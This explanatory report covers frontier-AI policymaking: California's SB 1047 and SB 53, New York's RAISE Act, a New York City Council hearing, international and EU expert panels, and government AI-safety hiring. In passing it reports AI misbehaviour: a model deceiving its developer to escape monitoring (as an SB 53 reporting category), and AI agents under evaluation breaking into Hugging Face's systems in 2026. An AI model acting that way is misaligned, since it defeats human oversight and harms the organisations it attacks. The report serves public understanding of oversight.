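The Action Fund was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in the California legislature in February 2024. The others were Encode, then called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations.

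*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a model, the developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee developers and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

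Researchers disagreed publicly about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind current AI, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would harm university researchers, small companies and developers who share their models openly. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with such risks. Wiener softened the bill in August, partly in response to Anthropic, which then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but he did not win over most of the industry. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* calls his effort the top target of Silicon Valley lobbyists that session. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed the bill.

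The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about AI's development. He also objected that the bill covered only the most advanced models and "could give the public a false sense of security", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The industry's complaint was nearly the opposite, that the bill went too far, and the law Newsom signed a year later also focused on the largest models, so his stated reasons probably do not fully explain the veto.

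### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of researchers to recommend an alternative to SB 1047. Li, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

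*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles and left the drafting of a law to others. The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) sums up the approach as "trust but verify". The California report mainly recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, and that legislators be able to adjust which companies the rules cover. It also favoured outside assessment of models and protection for whistleblowers.

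Wiener had already introduced SB 53 by then. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, along with the Secure AI Project. At first the bill dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. In July Wiener added rules on transparency, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further amendments to bring in more of the recommendations. In its second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the committee listed what the legislature had since removed. The table compares the July version, including the committee's amendments, with the final bill.

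| Recommendation | July 2025 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices | Safety protocol and a report on each model, for developers with revenue above $100 million | Kept, but the revenue threshold rose to $500 million; smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report |
| Outside assessment | Annual independent audits from 2030 | No audits; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
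| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same deadlines, with the 15-day reports going to the Office of Emergency Services; most categories now require actual harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents |
| Adjustable coverage | The Attorney General could change the definition of a large developer | The Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature decides |

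The July version of the bill required developers to report the theft of a model's weights. The final bill requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the state might not learn of a serious security failure until too late to prevent harm. Developers must still report some incidents that injure no one, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

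The legislature also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and let developers withhold their assessments of internally used models from the public, though they must send summaries to the state. But it broadened the definition of a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and kept the alternative test of $1 billion in damage. The bill never included the legal protection that the working group wanted for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

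The committee explained most of these cuts by saying that the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This is more direct evidence of influence than exists for the consultation on the US AI Action Plan. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, still opposed the bill in September. The state's chamber of commerce and two other trade groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

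OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply with California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements. The final bill meets a small part of this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Anthropic supported the bill.

The Senate had passed the early version 37 to 0. It passed the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Governor of California (2025) said that it built on the working group's recommendations, and Wiener's office said much the same. Both had reason to credit a neutral panel, since it let Newsom sign a frontier AI law without appearing to reverse himself. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a campaign of several years by Wiener and the sponsors.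 Both explanations can be true, because the working group gave the governor a policy he could accept while the sponsors kept a bill moving that Wiener could add it to.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors objected, as they had in California, that separate state laws would create conflicting rules.

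In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December 2025, and the legislature passed the amendments in 2026. The amendments removed the prohibition on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the law into line with SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

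Both states dropped the rule that would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, but kept the duty to publish and report. New York's sponsors could also point to a law that the largest companies already had to follow in California, which made it harder to argue that the remaining duties were unworkable.

### Testimony in 2026

Experts can also testify at a public hearing, where their words go on the record and opponents can answer them. Legislators can invite witnesses, and some can compel them to attend. ControlAI says its briefings in Canada led to a series of parliamentary hearings, where its staff and researchers from other safety organisations testified.

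The New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI on 5 October 2026. The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, said the testimony would help members examine the risks as they wrote legislation, according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. She also invited current and former employees of AI companies to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. Most outside advisers have to ask for a hearing, but Menin's office pressed AI companies to attend this one. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it.

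Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer also said that developers should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could keep the models under control, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). A legislator could turn that standard into a requirement more easily than a percentage, since nobody can reliably calculate the percentage.

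Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, told the Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Two other former insiders, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, testified remotely. People who have worked inside a company can describe how it makes decisions, which outside researchers usually can't see, but that experience helps them much less to predict whether humanity will survive. Coxon's most practical evidence was about a proposed "kill switch" for rogue AI systems. He said such tools might help in the short term but were unlikely to be enough later, and that developers needed to slow down.

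Menin already wanted to pass a package of AI bills when she asked Coxon to testify, so his testimony served partly to win support for them. The bills would require companies to get outside approval before using some AI systems in the city, let people sue developers for certain harms and give whistleblowers a share of the fines. Cities in California are less free to try such rules, because a late amendment to SB 53 restricts local regulation of frontier models.

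## Appointed expert panels and drafting groups

Members of an appointed panel work for months or years under a mandate from a government or an international body, whereas a witness at a hearing speaks briefly, often at the invitation of a legislator who already has bills in mind. Some panels summarise the evidence and leave the choice of policy to others. Other groups draft rules for companies, which gives the companies and the people the rules protect more reason to fight over the wording.

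### Mandate, selection and reply

A panel's mandate sets its subject and what it must produce, and usually determines whether members may recommend policies. The appointing body then issues an open call for members or asks governments to nominate them. Members declare their financial interests, draft a text, send it to reviewers and decide which comments to accept. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, follows a typical sequence. The group receives a request or picks a subject itself, its secretariat works out what officials need, a support team gathers research, and the group writes recommendations, according to the website that hosts the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

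The Commission has unusually detailed rules for its scientific panel on AI, which advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, and each of a few close neighbours such as Norway, gets between one and three places if it has qualified applicants. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. Applicants declare any interest, including those of close family, that others might reasonably think compromises them, and the Commission publishes members' declarations.

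Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The contract rule takes some judgement to apply. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, sits on the panel, and Apollo has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Few outsiders have examined frontier models before release, and the Commission would lose many of them if it excluded everyone with that kind of history.

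Most panels cannot make anyone follow their advice. The UK's Council for Science and Technology wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recommending a single government lead on AI sovereignty and suggesting that the government explore a publicly governed British model. The Cyprus Mail reported that the government did not immediately respond to journalists' questions about the letter. The EU's scientific panel has a stronger position because the AI Office must process its formal alerts within two weeks.

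The table compares four bodies that have shaped AI policy since 2023.

| Body | Who appoints | Part of AI companies | Product | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The UK chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Review the draft | Summary of evidence | None |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | Members can come from the private sector | Annual report and shorter briefs | None |
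| Drafters of the EU code of practice | European Commission | Comment on drafts and attend separate workshops | Voluntary rules | Commission and member states assess the code |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Providers' staff may not be members | Advice and alerts | AI Office must process alerts |

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain wanted a shared account of what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work on that account since then. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February, shortly before a summit in India.

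More than 30 people wrote it. Their listed employers are mostly universities, research institutes and non-profits, and none is a company that develops frontier models. Specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel nominated by governments, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers accepted the comments they thought appropriate.

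Governments therefore have less control over the report than over the best-known climate assessments, whose summaries they approve line by line. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who could give technical feedback but had no veto. The published list includes China but not the United States. The British government has a larger role than the others because AISI provides the secretariat jointly with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the Crown owns the copyright.

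Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 30 organisations reviewed it as civil society, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla. The label is again loose, since this group also included NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade association.

The contributors disagree about a great deal. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, has warned that AI could end humanity. Another senior adviser, Arvind Narayanan, and one of the writers, Sayash Kapoor, have argued elsewhere that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades. The writers handle such differences mainly by describing a range of outcomes and pointing out gaps in the evidence. For instance, they say AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. For the 2026 edition, they added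 scenarios and forecasts based on work by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

This approach keeps the argument civil but hides how opinion divides. A minister cannot tell from the passage on 2030 whether 2% of contributors or half of them expect a dramatic acceleration. The text also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor or any government.

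The report makes no policy recommendations. It is meant to inform policymakers, who face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report probably also avoids recommendations for diplomatic reasons. Governments that disagree about regulation can all nominate advisers to a summary of research, but some would have stayed away from a report that argued for or against licensing.

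The choice of subject still favours some policies over others. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these out to focus on risks from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues explain that a narrower report complements broader assessments, including the UN's. However, an official who reads only the 2026 edition will learn little about the harms that many rights groups prioritise.

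Governments have used the report mostly as a shared basis for discussion. They presented it at successive summits, and researchers at a 2025 conference backed by the Singapore government used it to draw up a list of priorities for safety research. California's working group on frontier AI also drew on the 2025 edition, which links the report indirectly to SB 53. In Rich's terms this is conceptual use, and it would be hard to show that any government passed a law or set a budget because of the report. Ministers from Britain and India say in their forewords that they hope it will guide policymakers, which is weaker evidence of influence than a decision that cites it.

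### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended the members after an open call, and the Assembly voted on the list.

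Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China, Russia and the United States' European allies in favour. The vote gives the panel a broader mandate than the safety report has, but the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, opposes the panel.

The panel's scope is much broader than the safety report's. Its preliminary report covers subjects including the economy, the environment, human rights, democracy, culture and child safety (UN News, 2026). The panel released that report on 1 July 2026 and plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Like the safety report's writers, its members are supposed to stay out of policy. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific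 Panel on AI* describes their mandate as strictly scientific and non-political.

That line is hard to maintain in public. When Guterres launched the preliminary report, he told governments not to wait. At the Security Council in September, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A scientist may hold such a view, but diplomats who hear it from a co-chair may take it for the panel's.

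The panel can also publish quickly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a short brief on the incident on 21 September, and the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The members concluded that stopping these agents gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable ones. They distinguished what had happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

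On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction. They had presumably agreed the text before the brief came out, so the timing is little evidence of the panel's influence. Guterres did respond directly, supporting the brief and encouraging experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

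### Drafting the EU code of practice

The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had to add detail to duties that the AI Act states in a few paragraphs. The Act requires companies that provide such models to document them and to have a policy on copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the law, while other companies must show this in some other way.

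In September 2024 nearly 1,000 people joined the opening online meeting. They came from AI companies, other businesses, universities, rights groups and associations of authors and artists. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs and split the work among four groups:

- transparency and copyright, under Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert
- identifying and assessing systemic risks, under Matthias Samwald
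- technical measures against those risks, under Bengio
- companies' internal governance, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The chairs decided what to write. They published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. After each draft, participants sent written comments and discussed the text in their groups. The final version appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the date set in the Act and three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The Commission and the member states then approved it as an adequate way to comply.

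Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### How discrimination became optional

The drafts differed on whether companies had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The first draft listed it among six systemic risks for companies to assess, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The second draft kept it on the main list. In the third, the chairs moved it to a separate list of risks that companies could consider, while cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control stayed on the compulsory list.

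The dispute centered on the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on, among other things, public safety or fundamental rights. The first condition supports a short list of risks, because simpler software can cause some of the same harms. A simple program that ranks job applicants, for example, can discriminate as badly as a frontier model, and the Act has separate rules for recruitment software. The industry group CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, argued more generally that the code should not add to the Act's requirements.

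Rights groups relied on the second condition, which names fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the process after the third draft because it thought the text neglected the threat to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They argued that narrowing a law through a code of practice was undemocratic.

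The final text is a compromise. Companies must assess the four risks on the compulsory list in every case. They must also look for risks to fundamental rights, and rights groups won back a duty to consider discrimination, but each company decides for itself whether its model poses systemic risks of these kinds.

### Complaints about access

Some participants had more contact with the chairs than others. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Most civil society groups were limited to large online meetings, where they typed questions into an app and other participants voted on them.

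The Commission had announced the workshops at the start. It explained that providers were the ones who would have to follow the code, and promised to share minutes with the other participants. The Act gives this some support, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

Drafters need to ask a provider whether a test is feasible before they require it. But the provider benefits if they believe the test is infeasible, and a rights group that reads the minutes afterwards can't challenge the claim when it is made. Giving independent evaluators a place in those workshops would have been fairer, because they know the tests and don't have to comply with the code.

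Providers did not get everything they wanted. They had objected to compulsory testing by outsiders, but the final code still requires independent external evaluation of the riskiest models. It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Rights groups got less than they asked for, but having less access than providers is only one possible reason. The other side had a reasonable legal argument based on the Act's definition, and the chairs may have found it convincing.

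### The EU scientific panel's alerts

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine model providers, and its scientific panel can prompt it to investigate. Members may send a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is capable enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

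An alert needs the votes of more than half the members, currently at least 31 of 60. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it. The office can demand information from the provider, evaluate the model or require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also close the alert without doing any of these, and the rules do not require it to give reasons. This is odd, because the office must give reasons when it turns down the panel's other formal request, which is for the Commission to obtain documents from a company and needs the support of only a third of the members.

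The Commission originally expected alerts to matter most before its own powers took effect. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on them during the year from August 2025, when the duties applied but it could not yet fully investigate. The Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

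The Commission had reported no qualified alert in its published accounts of the panel's work as of late November 2026. The panel could have issued one without the public knowing, because the rules let the Commission withhold panel opinions that contain confidential business information.

The panel has also influenced enforcement less formally. On 9 October Virkkunen convened a special meeting about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. Members then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every containment breach by a model, including whether it affected the EU and what the company had changed since. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry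 as the first test of the rules.

An alert would have added little here, because the Hugging Face attack had been public for months and the AI Office was already acting. The power to issue alerts would be more useful if members noticed a danger that officials had missed. To do that, they need information about models, which outsiders often depend on the companies to provide.

The panel's technical advice also cannot settle whether the law applies. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models on the market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute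 the Act's scope. If the companies challenge the inquiry in court, judges will have to decide whether the Act applies.

The Advisory Forum, which represents industry, civil society and academia, also advises the Commission. Its co-chair, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, criticised the weakening of fundamental rights in the code when she worked on AI policy at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that in November 2026 she and the scientific panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, spoke to the member states' representatives about their two bodies.

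The same people often serve on several panels. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel, led one of the code's drafting groups and now sits on the EU's scientific panel. Bengio and colleagues name at least nine others on the European Commission's list of panel members as contributors to the 2026 safety report or informal reviewers of it. Few people have the necessary expertise, and those who serve on several bodies carry knowledge between them. But when these bodies agree about a risk, officials should not count each body's view as an independent opinion.

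### The US consortium and the value of relationships

The US government tried a much larger and looser arrangement in February 2024, when NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits. Members signed a research agreement with NIST and joined working groups on subjects such as testing models and labelling AI-generated content. They could contribute expertise, but NIST decided what went into its guidance.

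*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) used the consortium as one of two case studies. The other was the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network in which researchers and government staff learn from one another. The paper concerns sociotechnical research, which examines AI together with the institutions and people that use it. Oduro and colleagues argue that influence depends on building relationships and coping with the unequal positions of academics, officials and practitioners. They conclude that "translating" findings into simpler language for policymakers, as researchers in this field are often told to do, is not enough.

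They know both cases closely, which has advantages and drawbacks. Three of the four work at Data & Society, a New York research institute that runs the collaborative and joined the consortium. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (2024), Oduro and a colleague, Kneese, had already urged the government to bring in more social scientists. Because both cases were chosen for their focus on collaboration, they also can't show how researchers would have fared with a good summary but no relationship.

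*The Science of Using Science* (2016), by Laurenz Langer, Janice Tripney and David Gough, reviewed research on ways to get decision-makers to use evidence. It found that making research available rarely worked unless people also had the opportunity and motivation to use it. It also found little support for unstructured contact between researchers and decision-makers. Relationships between the two groups seem to help when they have a definite task, such as preparing guidance that an official has to publish.

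ControlAI got meetings with British parliamentarians it had never met, which also complicates the argument. A researcher who knows an official can learn which question the official needs answered and when, but someone still has to write the short version for the minister.

A more serious limit is that the government can change the consortium's priorities. A federal advisory committee had recommended that the US AI Safety Institute address broader social concerns as well as engineering, according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, NIST sent consortium members a revised research agreement. Wired reported that NIST had removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and had asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute CAISI and directed it towards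 national security and American competitiveness.

Members who had spent a year getting to know NIST's staff could not prevent this decision, because the staff had not made it. Members who studied discrimination lost their place in the programme, while those who worked on cyberattacks or biological weapons could probably continue much as before. Oduro and colleagues recommend that researchers also take part in policymaking from within government, through existing routes that many academics do not know about.

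## Joining government, and the skills that carry over

A researcher who takes a government job may write the summary that a minister reads, instead of relying on someone else to summarise the research accurately. The job also gives access to documents and meetings that are closed to outsiders. In return, the researcher usually accepts lower pay and less freedom to publish or criticise.

### Routes into government

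An ordinary civil service job can be permanent, but many technical specialists come for a limited period. The table lists the main routes.

| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service job | Government | The department or agency | Permanent, or a fixed term of a few years |
| US political appointment | Government | Agency head or White House | At most until the administration changes |
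| US congressional staff | Congress | A legislator or committee | No fixed term |
| Assignment under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency, the home employer or both | The agency | Up to two years, with a possible two-year extension |
| UK secondment | The department and home employer agree a split | The department | Up to two years |
| Policy fellowship | Usually the organisation that runs it | The host office | One or two years |

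In the United States, political appointees leave with the President who chose them, while career civil servants stay. Appointees have more say over an agency's direction, but they almost always need ties to the President's party. 80,000 Hours advises against starting in a junior civil service job, because promotion to an influential one takes a long time. It suggests that people who want to work in Congress join a legislator's personal staff and later move to a committee. This advice suits policy generalists better than technical specialists, whom agencies sometimes recruit directly into the work they already do.

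CAISI recruits using direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. In one notice, CAISI sought a "Member of Technical Staff", a job title borrowed from AI companies, to evaluate American and foreign models and brief officials. Applicants need at least a year of specialised technical experience, which a degree can't replace, and CAISI ignores anything after the second page of a résumé. It can extend the appointment up to four years without another competition.

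The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government, a federally funded research centre or certain non-profits. The person keeps a job at the home institution but works under the agency's supervision and must obey federal rules on conflicts of interest. Companies don't qualify, so an engineer at Anthropic can't use this route. IFP mentions these assignments as one way to enlarge CAISI's staff temporarily, but considers them too piecemeal to meet even the centre's minimum needs.

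A policy fellowship is a funded, time-limited placement in a government office or think tank. TechCongress places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and related subjects in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. In Congress, the fellowship organisation pays the fellows and the host office assigns their work, so an office that can't afford an AI specialist gets one free. This arrangement has led to a dispute over who funds the fellowships. The oldest large scheme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, began in 1973 and has placed thousands of scientists, most of whom worked on subjects other than AI.

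80,000 Hours rates fellowships among the best ways into policy work because they come with training, mentors and a network. Its guide also lists the Presidential Management Fellowship as a way into White House offices, but in February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to end that programme. His administration has since set up the US Tech Force. By autumn 2026 the force had hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers to secure government systems, according to White House figures in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

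### The British exceptions to open competition

British law normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this, allows exceptions for a limited time. Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit.

A department can make most of these appointments itself, usually for up to two years. It needs the Civil Service Commission's approval in advance for anyone at director level or above, or on a salary that reaches the director scale (Civil Service Commission, 2024). The Commission can also approve a group of named people together, though *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (Civil Service Commission, 2025) describes such approvals as rare. Secondments also count as exceptions.

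Exceptions are a small but regular part of British civil service recruitment. The Civil Service Commission recorded 4,498 of them in 2024–25, about 7% of all appointments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, uses them often. DSIT's *Response* to questions about its appointments after the 2024 election says that many recent exceptions were for technical staff on short-term contracts at AISI, whose skills the civil service did not have.

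The Civil Service Commission also ran a recruitment pilot with AISI. According to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the safeguards include publishing every exception the Commission approves at director level and above, and the Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, credited the arrangement with letting the institute compete for specialists who are in demand worldwide. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said the arrangement had not lowered standards. Both were describing their own scheme, but AISI's workforce gives some support to Leung's claim.

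### Working at AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. The New York Times reported that the whole institute had roughly 100 employees, which is probably too low, since AISI also employs people in policy, operations and strategy.

They come from AI companies, universities, non-profits and the intelligence agencies. Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Chris Summerfield, a research director, came from the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Xander Davies, who leads a team that tries to break through models' safeguards, is an American who joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

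Foreigners can join the UK's AI Security Institute more easily than most government offices. According to its *Careers* guidance, technical jobs are open to almost all nationalities and the institute can sponsor visas. Non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Some jobs also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain for the lower levels and at least ten for the highest. Most US federal jobs require US citizenship.

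Candidates for technical jobs at AISI take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Candidates for non-technical jobs have the same number of interviews, sometimes with a presentation or take-home task. AISI doesn't require these candidates to use the rigid format that civil service interviewers often expect, in which each answer describes a situation, task, action and result. That probably helps policy specialists from outside government who have never learned the format.

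The AI Security Institute gets around civil service pay scales by adding a "technical allowance" to base salary. Most offers total between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest* notice for researchers. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. At the top level, that contribution is about £21,600 a year, roughly half what it would be if it applied to the full £145,000.

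The New York Times reported that many AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion. Few people can afford to ignore sums like these, so AISI depends on recruits who care about the work, and some of them will leave when their finances or families require it.

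### Budgets on both sides of the Atlantic

AISI receives £66 million a year, about $88 million. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Chancellor, John Healey, included the money in his Budget. Neither article says what period the £120 million covers, so it can't simply be added to the yearly figure.

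CAISI has much less funding than AISI. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brought its 2026 total to about $15 million. Published comparisons differ partly because some leave out the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes it and finds that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* leaves it out and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's.

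| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $88 million), before the new money | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical, plus other teams | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Advertised technical pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | $120,579 to $195,200 |

The top salaries are almost the same, since £145,000 is about $195,000. The American range comes from a research scientist job that NIST (2025) advertised in Washington or San Francisco, where the AI companies are concentrated and pay the most. AISI's main advantage over CAISI is therefore the number of people it can employ. IFP estimates that one technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent nothing on computing.

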